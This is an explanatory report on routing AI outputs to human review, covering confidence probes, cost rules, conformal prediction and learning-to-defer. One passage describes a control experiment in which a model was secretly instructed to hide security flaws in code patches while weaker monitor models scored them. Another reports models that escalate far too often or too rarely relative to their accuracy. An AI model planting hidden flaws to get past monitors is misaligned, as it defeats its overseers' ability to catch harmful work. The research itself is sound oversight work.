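where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They learned the weights w and b from about 75,000 answers that a program had graded as right or wrong. The probe had an AUROC of 0.88. With a threshold that kept the automated answers 95% accurate, its automation rate was 62%, compared with 15% for token probabilities. The other 38% of answers contained about 85% of the mistakes. Stated confidence took only eight different values across all the answers, and no threshold on it reached even 90% accuracy.

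Results from other studies don't agree on which signal is best. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models on factual questions, using the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested three models that used software tools to do office tasks, and tried to detect wrong tool calls. These are the AUROCs, with ranges across models for the tool calls:

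| Signal | Alves and Vermeersch | *The First Token Knows* | Bhandari and Lingthep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Agreement between samples | not tested | 0.79 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.70 | not tested |
| Probe | 0.88 | not tested | 0.62–0.70 |

The probe performed best in one study and did no better than token probabilities in another, though the differences on ordinary tool calls were not statistically significant. One likely reason is that Bhandari and Lingthep had only about a thousand training examples across all three models. Their probes also read the model's state before the model wrote the call. Ghosh and colleagues compared agreement, a probe and stated confidence on the same 842 questions. Agreement was best at separating right from wrong answers, and stated confidence was worst. On very hard questions, *When LLMs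 Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found none of the signals it tested reliable enough to use alone, although it used only 50 questions from each collection.

All of these models are small, except possibly the one in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, whose size is not public. At least for small models, token probabilities seem a sensible default, and a probe is worth building when a firm has the model's weights and tens of thousands of graded answers.

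Calibration is a poor basis for choosing between signals. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 7 points, compared with 22 for the probe, but the gap was small because stated confidence stayed close to the model's overall accuracy of 81%. A score of 81% for every answer would be perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing which ones to review. A standard rescaling cut the probe's gap to 0.6 points, but no such rescaling can improve a poor ranking.

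Long tasks are harder to score. Suppose an agent takes twenty steps and each has a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 12%. If the errors all occur in the same attempts, it is 90%, and if they are spread out so that every attempt has at least one, it is zero. So the firm can't work out the chance that the whole task succeeds from the confidence in each step alone, even if that confidence is perfectly calibrated. In experiments reported in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline based only on the number of steps taken.

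Simple probes may also work less well on models that reason at length before answering. For one such model, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a slightly more complex one.

### When doubt justifies a review

A firm can use the cost rule to turn a confidence score into a trigger. In terms of e, the chance that an answer is wrong, escalating is cheaper when

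e > c_ℓ / c_w,

where c_ℓ is the cost of a review and c_w the cost of a mistake. If a review costs $5 and a mistake costs $100, people should review every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold does as well for a calibrated model, and that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost. An overconfident model leads the firm to skip answers that a person should have seen. If the model understates its chance of being right by ten percentage points, every answer seems to have at least a 10% chance of error, so the firm reviews them all, including those that are certain to be right.

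The rule assumes that a review always fixes the mistake. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a version for a second checker who is right only with probability q. Shaikh has a stronger model in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for a person. Escalating now costs c_ℓ + (1 − q) × c_w, so it is worthwhile only when

e > c_ℓ / c_w + (1 − q).

If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 15%. There is no point in paying this reviewer to check an answer that has a 10% chance of being wrong, because the reviewer is just as likely to be wrong.

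### What happens when the model decides for itself

A firm could skip the scoring and let the model choose which cases to escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral). The tasks came from records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would judge a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. A fifth task, about dilemmas for self-driving cars, served only as a check. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

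How often a model escalates depends on its estimate of its own accuracy and its tolerance for risk. To separate the two, the researchers gave the models hints of known accuracy, such as the fact that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. They plotted each model's escalation rate against the accuracy of the prediction, fitted a line, and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

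All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, but their thresholds varied widely. GPT-5-mini's was about 53%, just above chance for a choice between two options, while the smaller GPT-5-nano's was 91%. The small Qwen model's was 56% and the large one's was 81%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even at 100% accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. If one mistake is as bad as four reviews, the right threshold is 75%, so some of these models escalated far too little and others far too much.

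The researchers then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. On average, GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was 80% and its real accuracy was 78%, but it underestimated itself by 38 points on one group of loan applications and overestimated itself by 27 points on one group of comments. Mixtral overestimated itself the most, at 97%, and still escalated nearly everything. A firm would have to measure both a model's self-assessment and its threshold for escalating, because one doesn't predict the other.

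Prompting helped, but how much depended on the model. The researchers tried telling models that a mistake cost four times as much as escalating, letting them reason for longer, and doing both. This table gives the share of decisions to act or escalate that matched the cost rule:

| Intervention | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stating the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
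| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write in their introduction that stating the costs has no effect on its own. That is roughly true of Qwen but not of GPT-5-mini, which improved by 11 points.

Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned the small Qwen model on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost of a mistake and compared it with the cost of escalating. The model then followed the cost rule at least 98% of the time in every test, including the film task, which was not in its training data. Without the hints, it gave an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and followed the rule only about 84% of the time. When a mistake cost four times as much as a review, that fell to between 48% and 68%. So the training taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate how likely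 it was to be wrong. Outside an experiment nobody supplies the accuracy, so the quality of the confidence signal matters more than the rule.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software vendor, Claude Code did so in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

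Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. In 35% of the cases where Claude Code stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches, in 13% it was clarifying a vague request, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. These are mostly gaps in the agent's information about the user's wishes and systems, and a model that is good at detecting them can still miss errors in its finished answers.

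### Conformal prediction

Many firms can't put a price on a mistake. They may find it easier to name an acceptable failure rate, which conformal prediction takes as an input. The method also needs a score for each possible answer, but the scores don't have to be calibrated.

In split conformal prediction, engineers set aside N labelled cases that the model did not train on. For each one they compute a nonconformity score, which is high when the right answer looks strange to the model. A common choice is

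s_i = 1 − f(x_i, y_i),

where f(x_i, y_i) is the probability that the model gave to the right answer y_i on input x_i. They choose an acceptable miss rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q̂. For a new input x, the prediction set is every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q̂:

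C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂ }.

If the set contains exactly one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise it escalates.

Suppose a system sends each customer email to the billing, delivery, returns or technical support department. The engineers have nine labelled emails and accept a miss rate of 20%. On these emails, the model gave the right department probabilities of 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The nonconformity scores are therefore 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, q̂ is the eighth score, 0.65, and the sets include every department with a probability of at least 0.35.

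| New email | Billing | Delivery | Returns | Technical | Prediction set | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | billing | the system sends it to billing |
| B | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.05 | billing, delivery | a person decides |
| C | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | none | a person decides |

*Classification with Reject Option* interprets the two kinds of escalation differently. A set with several answers means the model can't choose between plausible options, while an empty set means no answer looks normal, possibly because the input is unfamiliar. But the model can also give a confident wrong answer to an unfamiliar input, and then the set contains only that answer and nobody reviews it.

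The proof of the guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new email's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The set leaves out the right department only if the new score is higher than the eighth-lowest calibration score, which makes it ninth or tenth of the ten. The chance of that is 2 in 10, so set coverage is 80%. A bad model gives larger sets and more escalations but the same set coverage, because the proof doesn't depend on how good the model is.

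Free text has no fixed list of answers, so the method needs an extra step to create one. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) studied robots that take instructions in ordinary language. If someone asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which. Their system has a language model write four possible next actions, labels them A to D, and adds an option E for anything not on the list. The model then chooses a letter, and its probabilities for the five letters are the scores. Using letters also solves the problem of one answer having several wordings. For tasks with several steps, the system scores the sequence by its least confident step, so the guarantee applies to the whole task rather than to each step. Across their experiments, the robots needed 10% to 24% less help than with other methods.

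They guarantee that the robot completes the task at least as often as the user specified, provided the person chooses correctly whenever the right action is among the options.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal prediction guarantees the coverage of its prediction sets only on average, over all calibration sets and all new cases. This guarantee, called marginal coverage, allows coverage to be lower for a particular calibration set or group of cases.

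A firm has only one calibration set, and *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that the miss rate for any particular set can be far from the target. For a target of 80%, the typical deviation is about 12 points with nine calibration cases and about 2 points with 400. Ren, Dixit and colleagues used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, which made them 99% sure that their calibration set met the target.

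Good average coverage can also hide very poor coverage of some groups. If 90% of the emails are in English, and set coverage is 85% for those but only 35% for the rest, the average is still 80%. A firm can repair this for groups it knows about by calibrating each one separately, if it has enough labelled cases. Ideally the guarantee would hold for every individual input (conditional coverage), but standard conformal prediction doesn't provide that. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) notes that sets can reach 90% on average by covering only the straightforward cases. The misses then fall on the harder cases, which is the worst outcome when the sets are used to choose what people review.

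The most important gap for a firm is that the guarantee doesn't cover the error rate among the answers that go out unreviewed. *Classification with Reject Option* examines this for questions with two possible answers. A set with both answers is never wrong and an empty set always is, so the remaining misses must all be in sets with one answer. If the overall miss rate is exactly ε, then

P(wrong | one answer) = (ε − P(empty)) / P(one answer).

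Suppose a lender runs 1,000 applications with ε = 10%, so 100 sets miss the right answer. If 600 sets contain both answers and none are empty, all 100 misses are among the 400 applications that the system decides alone. The system gets a quarter of those decisions wrong, even though its sets have the guaranteed 90% coverage. Methods such as *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) produce more single-answer sets at the same coverage. If the lender had 800 of them instead of 400, the error rate would be 12.5%, still above 10%.

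*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a different procedure, which uses a calibrated threshold and can directly bound the error rate among the cases that a system decides automatically. The basic idea is a statistical test. Suppose 59 calibration cases pass a threshold that the firm fixed in advance, and the model got all 59 right. If the true error rate were 5% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. If the firm tries many thresholds, it has to test each one more strictly, because one may pass by luck.

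All of these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases, and they can break when the inputs change.

### Controlling the mistakes that get through

Conformal risk control extends the method from missed answers to other kinds of loss. It works for any loss that can only fall, or stay the same, as the threshold gets stricter. For a firm with a review queue, the loss could be 1 when a wrong answer goes out unreviewed and 0 otherwise. A stricter threshold sends more answers to people, so this loss can't rise. (The error rate among unreviewed answers can rise, if the stricter threshold removes mostly right ones, which is why it needs a separate test.)

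With n calibration cases and a target of α, the firm picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

(mistakes let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine mistakes. If the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, the average chance that an output is an unreviewed mistake is at most 1%. For the firm with 10,000 outputs a day, that means at most 100 unreviewed mistakes a day on average, instead of 300. But the guarantee doesn't limit the number of reviews. Under the normal-curve model, the firm would need about 3,000 reviews a day to catch the other 200 mistakes using a trigger with an AUROC of 0.76, and its team can do 500.

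Conformal decision theory drops the assumption of exchangeability. It has no fixed calibration set and instead adjusts the system's caution after every case. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use it to control an AI agent with the help of weaker models. Let λ_t be the level of caution at case t, and let ℓ_t be 1 if the outcome was bad and 0 if it was fine. The update is

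λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η × (ℓ_t − α),

where α is the target rate of bad outcomes and η sets the size of the steps. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, one bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and each good one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 good outcomes to cancel one bad one, which corresponds to a rate of one in twenty.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T cases, the average loss is exactly

α + (λ_T − λ_0) / (ηT).

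Suppose that above some level λ̄ the agent is so cautious that it always takes a safe default action. Then there are no bad outcomes above λ̄ to push λ higher, so it can overshoot by at most one step. The average loss is therefore at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ_0)/η + 1] / T.

If λ̄ is 1, λ_0 is 0 and η is 0.1, the extra term is 11/T, which is 11 percentage points after 100 cases and about 0.1 percentage points after 10,000. The argument holds for any type of case in any order, even if an adversary picks them.

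In Overman and Bayati's system, the agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. Each overseer, which can be a smaller model, then scores every action. The penalty Δ is the total difference between an action's scores and those of the safe default. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λΔ, where λ is the weight given to the penalty. It follows the agent's preference when λ is low and takes the default when λ is high. For a firm, the default could be escalating to a person.

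The experiment used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The minimal patch, which never had a planted flaw, served as the default. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the patches, and each saw only four randomly chosen files from the project.

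| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets, but with a 5% target it solved only slightly more problems than the rule that always chose the minimal patch. The guarantee covers the rate of bad outcomes, which the system can keep low by being cautious nearly all the time. How much useful work it does depends on how well the overseers can tell bad actions from good ones. Results were better in a text adventure game with ethical choices, where a 15% target cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. With a 5% target, the violation rate was 6.2% because the game lasted only 100 steps. Overman and Bayati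 add that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

The method also needs feedback after each case on whether the outcome was bad. Overman and Bayati knew which patches had flaws because they had planted them. They prove that random errors and limited delays in this feedback do little harm, but a firm may never learn that an answer it sent out unreviewed was wrong. If the firm counts an answer as correct whenever it hears nothing back, and it hears about only half of its mistakes, a controller that holds the recorded error rate at 5% lets through mistakes at a rate of 10%.

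## The case for sending people what they would do better than the model

Supporters of learning to defer think that novelty and uncertainty are not enough to decide which cases people should review. A strange input or an uncertain answer may mean the model is wrong, but sending it to a person helps only if the person is more likely to be right. Shaikh's version of the cost rule allows for reviewers who make mistakes, but assumes their accuracy is the same on every case. Learning to defer drops this assumption and aims to identify which cases people are good at.

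In the standard version, the person takes over the decision instead of checking the model's answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, work out the ideal rule. Let x be the input, Y the right answer and M the person's answer. The system should defer when

P(M = Y | x) ≥ max_y P(Y = y | x).

The left side is the person's chance of being right. The right side is the probability of the most likely answer, which is the best chance any model can have from x alone. A person can do better by knowing something x leaves out, such as medical details that privacy rules keep from the model.

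One of their experiments shows how the model can have low confidence in a case and still be more accurate than the person. A simulated person sorts CIFAR-10 photographs, recognising some of the ten kinds of object perfectly and guessing among all ten for the rest. Suppose this person knows planes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and a photograph has a 45% chance of showing a dog, 40% a horse and 15% a deer. A confidence trigger would probably send it to the person, who is certain to be right if it shows a deer but otherwise has one chance in ten. The person's overall chance of being right is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1, or 23.5%, while the model has a 45% chance if it answers "dog", so the model should keep the case. If another photograph is 90% likely to be a cat and 10% likely to be a deer, the model's confidence is fairly high, but the person is certain to be right and should get it.

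### Learning the rule from past decisions

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the system has to learn from cases with a known right answer y and a recorded human answer m. The goal is to minimise the number of mistakes that the model and the person make between them. Neural networks can't be trained on that number directly, because it jumps when a decision flips and training needs a function that changes smoothly. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth function chosen so that minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the mistakes.

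Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate adds one output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier. The network turns its scores into positive shares q that add up to 1, and the loss on each training case is

−log q_y − 1[m = y] × log q_defer,

where 1[m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the network for putting a large share on the right answer. The second rewards it for putting a large share on "defer", but only when the person was right.

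To see why this works, take the average loss over all cases with the same input x. Write η_y for the probability that y is the right answer and α for the person's chance of being right. The average is

−Σ η_y log q_y − α log q_defer,

and it is lowest when each share is proportional to its weight. The weights add up to 1 + α, so the best shares are η_y/(1 + α) for each answer and α/(1 + α) for "defer". In the dog example they are 0.36 for a dog, 0.32 for a horse, 0.12 for a deer and 0.19 for "defer". Dividing everything by the same number doesn't change the order, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when the ideal rule would defer.

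That proof assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. With less data, the main alternative is to train one network to find the right answer and another to predict whether the person will be right, and compare their confidence. With 2,000 training images and a simulated person who knew five kinds of object, Mozannar and Sontag's method got 70.1% of the final answers right, compared with 62.3% for the two separate networks. With the full training set, the average advantage was only about one percentage point.

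Training everything together also lets the model specialise. If people are excellent at one group of cases, a simple model can use all its capacity on the others. But *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a bad idea in practice, because the model becomes worst at the cases it usually hands over and still has to answer them when reviewers are off sick. This objection is serious for a firm that can review only 5% of its outputs.

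Two-stage methods avoid the problem. Engineers first train the model and leave it fixed, then train a separate router to choose among several experts, counting the model as one of them (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025, *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*). This also suits a firm that buys its model and can't retrain it.

Having several reviewers creates another difficulty. The simplest extension of the surrogate loss gives each reviewer a "defer" output. With ideal training, each output's share is its chance of being right divided by 1 plus the sum of all the reviewers' chances of being right. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of being right and each of nine reviewers has a 90% chance. Dividing by 9.1 gives the model's answer a share of 0.104 and each reviewer 0.099. The order is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from five points to about half a point, so a small training error could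 reverse the order.

In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem and a proposed fix that rewards only the highest-scoring reviewer among those who were right. The fix lowers the scores of the others who were right, so the system may stop using someone who specialises in rare cases. That would do the most harm where training data is thin, because the specialist may be the only person who can help. Their method estimates each reviewer's chance of being right with a separate output, so raising one estimate doesn't require lowering another. It kept using such specialists in simulations and beat the older loss in all 36 matched comparisons on pictures of clothing.

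Computing any of these losses requires knowing whether each reviewer was right on each training case, so early methods required every reviewer to label every case. With nine reviewers and 10,000 training cases, that is 90,000 reviews. A team that can do 500 a day would need 180 days, during which it could review nothing else. In normal work, usually only one person reviews each case.

DeSalvo and colleagues reduce the number of expert answers needed for training by asking at most one expert about each case. They pick an expert at random, then decide whether to ask based on how much the routers that still fit the data disagree. An answer that had a one in ten chance of being collected counts ten times, which keeps the estimates unbiased. On ten standard datasets, the method matched the accuracy of full labelling with less than 40% of the expert answers. However, six of the datasets had only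 two experts, so asking at most one per case already halves the number of answers. The experts were also simulated. Each was perfect on one class and guessed on the others, a pattern that is much easier to learn than real expertise.

### Putting a price on each review

The ideal rule sends a case to a person whenever the person is even slightly more likely than the model to be right, which could be thousands of times a day. If reviewers can't handle that many, the cases can be ranked by expected gain, which is the person's chance of being right minus the model's, and reviewed from the top. If the review pile contains a case with a smaller gain than one outside it, swapping the two raises overall accuracy without adding any work. So no other way of choosing the same number of cases can do better.

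Suppose the firm's 10,000 daily outputs fall into four kinds. The numbers are invented, but they add up to the same 300 mistakes as before.

| Kind of output | Number | Model right | Person right | Gain per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 8,000 | 99% | 98% | −1 point |
| Technical | 1,300 | 95% | 99% | +4 points |
| Needs local knowledge | 400 | 80% | 95% | +15 points |
| Ambiguous | 300 | 75% | 70% | −5 points |

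A perfectly calibrated confidence trigger would send people the 300 ambiguous cases and 200 of those that need local knowledge. These 500 cases contain 115 of the model's mistakes, a capture rate of 38%. But people would make 15 more mistakes than the model on the ambiguous cases and 30 fewer on the others, so total mistakes would fall only from 300 to 285.

Ranking by gain sends reviewers all 400 cases that need local knowledge and 100 technical ones. These 500 cases contain only 85 of the model's mistakes, a capture rate of 28%, but the total number of mistakes falls to 236. When reviewers are much better at some kinds of case than others, the trigger with the higher capture rate can be the worse one.

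Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best rule puts a price on each decision-maker's time. It gives case x to whichever person or model a has the highest value of

μ_a(x) − λ_a,

where μ_a(x) is the chance that a is right and λ_a is the price. For the firm, the model's price can be zero, and the price of a review is the gain from the last one that the team can do. With 500 reviews a day the last one goes to a technical case, so the price is 4 points. It sets the cut-off: every case with a larger gain goes to a person, cases with a smaller gain don't, and the firm picks 100 of the 1,300 technical cases that are exactly at the cut-off.

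If half the team were away and only 250 reviews were possible, the gain from one more review would rise to 15 points and the team would review no technical cases. With more than 1,700 reviews, that gain would fall to zero, and the firm should leave the extra reviews unused because people would do worse than the model on the remaining cases. Comparing the gain with the cost of a review also shows whether the team is the right size. If a mistake costs $100, reviewing a technical case saves $4 on average. If the review costs $5, the firm should stop after 400 reviews.

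The right penalty for sending a case to a person is hard to know in advance, so Wu and colleagues adjust it as cases arrive. If people should get 5% of cases, a running total Q rises by 0.95 whenever a person gets one and falls by 0.05 whenever the model does, but never below zero. The penalty is ηQ, where η is a constant. A large η keeps the workload close to its target but makes the penalty fluctuate, which reduces accuracy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) similarly lets the penalty change with the reviewers' queue.

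Wu and colleagues tested their method on several pairs of decision-makers, including a human annotator and an image classifier sorting deliberately noisy photographs. The method made fewer mistakes than random assignment, however the work was divided between the two. But random assignment is a weak baseline, and a firm would want to know whether the method also beats sending people the cases where the model is least confident. Wu and colleagues also assumed that the right answer becomes known immediately after each decision.

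### DeCCaF and the fraud analysts

Using a single price means treating reviewers as interchangeable, but analysts differ in skill and in how many cases they can take. Alves and colleagues propose DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework), which assigns possible fraud cases to individual analysts in three steps.

A classifier estimates the chance that each application is fraudulent. Then a human expertise model predicts whether a given analyst would judge a given application correctly. This model pools the whole team's past decisions, so it can learn from one decision per case. Finally, a solver assigns a whole batch of cases together to maximize the total chance of being right, subject to a limit for each analyst.

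Looking at the whole batch helps because the best person for one case may be needed more for another. Suppose two analysts can each take one case. Analyst A has a 95% chance of being right on case 1 and 90% on case 2, while analyst B has a 90% chance on case 1 and 60% on case 2. Giving case 1 to A, the best person for it, leaves case 2 to B, for a total of 1.55 expected right answers. The solver would give case 1 to B and case 2 to A, for 1.80.

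Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones. Fraudulent applications made up 1.1% of the dataset. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, which were divided among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application, and DeCCaF had about 2,900 past decisions from each analyst. The six test scenarios combined two alert thresholds with three ratios between the cost of rejecting an honest applicant and the cost of accepting a fraudulent one.

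This table gives the average cost of mistakes per 100 alerts for the middle ratio, where accepting a fraudulent application costs 1 and rejecting an honest one costs 0.057. The alert model flagged about 5% of honest applications at the strict threshold and 15% at the loose one.

| Who decides | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody: reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
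| The classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Best available, with a separate model of each analyst | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Across the six scenarios, DeCCaF cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. It was significantly better than the alternatives in five. In the sixth, it beat random assignment in only 56% of the runs, which could easily be chance. This scenario was one of the two where false alarms cost least. In both, the expertise model's AUROC for predicting whether an analyst would be right was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

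The experiment is better evidence about which analyst should get a case than about which cases people should see. Analysts handled about 90% of the alerts and the classifier 10%, so reviews were scarce only in that each analyst could take a limited number of cases. The experiment also included no comparison with a simple confidence trigger.

*FiFAR* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset with 50 simulated fraud analysts, who differ in skill, in bias against older customers and in how much they follow the model's score. Each analyst can take only a limited number of cases per batch, and some analysts may be absent. In two of the paper's 300 test scenarios, analysts took a fifth of the cases and nobody was absent. The model alone had a loss of 918 in these scenarios. Sending people the cases where the model was least certain reduced the loss to about 754. Two versions of learning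 to defer, which also models the analysts' skill, reduced it less, to between 780 and 789.

The researchers simulated analysts because they found only two suitable public datasets with real decisions from several people. One has 4,374 chest X-rays. The other has 1,471 tweets labelled by 170 crowd workers, who each labelled about 87 tweets on average.

### Missing labels and uneven workloads

Newer methods try to learn from incomplete records and control how much work each person gets. The system in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) handles missing human labels by alternating between two steps. It estimates how likely each possible missing answer is, given its current model of that person, then updates its models of the people and the router as if those estimates were data.

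The system's score is its average accuracy over all automation rates, from people deciding everything to the model deciding everything. On an image task with two simulated experts, it scored 75.4 with complete labels. With 70% of each expert's labels missing, it scored 71.2, compared with 67.7 for a simple method that skips the missing labels. On pathology slides labelled by two real pathologists, the same loss of labels lowered the score from 89.5 to 88.4, and the simple method scored 87.1. On a third dataset, the score rose when labels were missing. The people who did best on the training images weren't the best on the test images, so complete labels had led the system to rely too much on the wrong person.

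Nguyen and colleagues also tested their system with no limit on the best expert's workload. Three pathologists had accuracies of 91%, 87% and 99%, and the model was to handle a quarter of the slides. Without a limit, the system sent 46% of all slides to the best pathologist and got 97.4% right. When they required an even split, each pathologist got between 23% and 26% of the slides, and accuracy fell to 96.4%. They call the benefit of overloading one person small, but the even split led to about 40% more mistakes. However, they point out that an overworked expert may not stay 99% accurate.

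In theory, adding a penalty for each review can produce any workload, but the right penalty is hard to set during training. On the image task, Nguyen and colleagues wanted the model to handle 20% of cases, so they added a penalty for missing that target. The model handled no cases with a penalty weight of 1 and all of them with a weight of 50, and searching between the two didn't help. They therefore build the workload limits into the step that estimates who should take each case.

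They also reject the simpler approach of training a router first and choosing the threshold afterwards, because it needs the scores of all the cases before anyone decides the first one. That is a problem for a system that must answer at once, but less of one for a firm that can collect a day's outputs, rank them and send the top 500 for review.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, add a third possibility besides the model or a person deciding alone, which is to combine the model's answer with one person's. With three experts, the system chooses among seven options for each case. Without a constraint it would almost never let the model decide alone, because the people are usually more accurate and their time costs nothing in training. So training includes the penalty

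[max(0, ε − average probability of choosing the model alone)]²,

where ε is the lowest acceptable automation rate. The weight on this penalty grows during training, so the system first learns to be accurate and then to stay within the budget.

The method had the highest accuracy, averaged over automation rates, on all seven benchmarks. On the four with real human labels, it beat the next-best method by 1.0 to 2.8 points. On a benchmark with simulated experts, it won by 7.7 points, so results with simulated people may exaggerate what a firm would gain.

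### Tired reviewers and rare cases

Most of these methods assume each person's accuracy stays the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy scans they correctly called healthy fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A router trained on their average accuracy would send them too few cases early in the morning and too many later.

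Mou and colleagues let the router consider the time and whether the person's recent answers were right. They simulated three people whose accuracy followed the records of real image annotators, and overall accuracy rose by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from learning each person's usual pattern of accuracy over a session. Feedback on recent answers mattered more when someone departed from that pattern, but the system gets this feedback only on cases it defers. They warn that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a tired expert has recovered.

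The methods also generally assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Montreuil and colleagues, for example, define the problem over a single distribution of inputs, right answers and expert predictions. This assumption excludes ordinary distribution shift. It also excludes inputs that people craft to mislead the router, which robust deferral tries to handle.

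Even without a shift, the router has the least training data on rare cases. In the DeCCaF experiment, a type of application that makes up one in a thousand alerts would appear about three times among an analyst's 2,900 past decisions. An analyst who is right only 60% of the time on such cases has a 22% chance of getting all three right and looking perfect. Pooling nine analysts gives about 26 decisions, enough to estimate the team's accuracy roughly but not to tell which analyst is best.

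If the model also had few examples of that type, its own estimated chance of being right is unreliable too. The expected gain is the difference between the estimates for people and for the model, so it is least reliable on the inputs that people would review under the training-coverage view. A firm can collect more human answers on rare cases, but it has to use reviews on them before it knows whether people do better than the model.

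## The case for rules based on stakes, automated reviewers and random audits

Supporters of rules based on stakes think an output should get more checking the more harm a mistake in it could do. Sending outputs to people only when the model is uncertain can let the worst mistakes through, because a model can be confident and wrong about an action that nobody can undo. Supporters would have people check the outputs with the highest stakes, leave the routine ones to software, and have people review a random sample of the rest.

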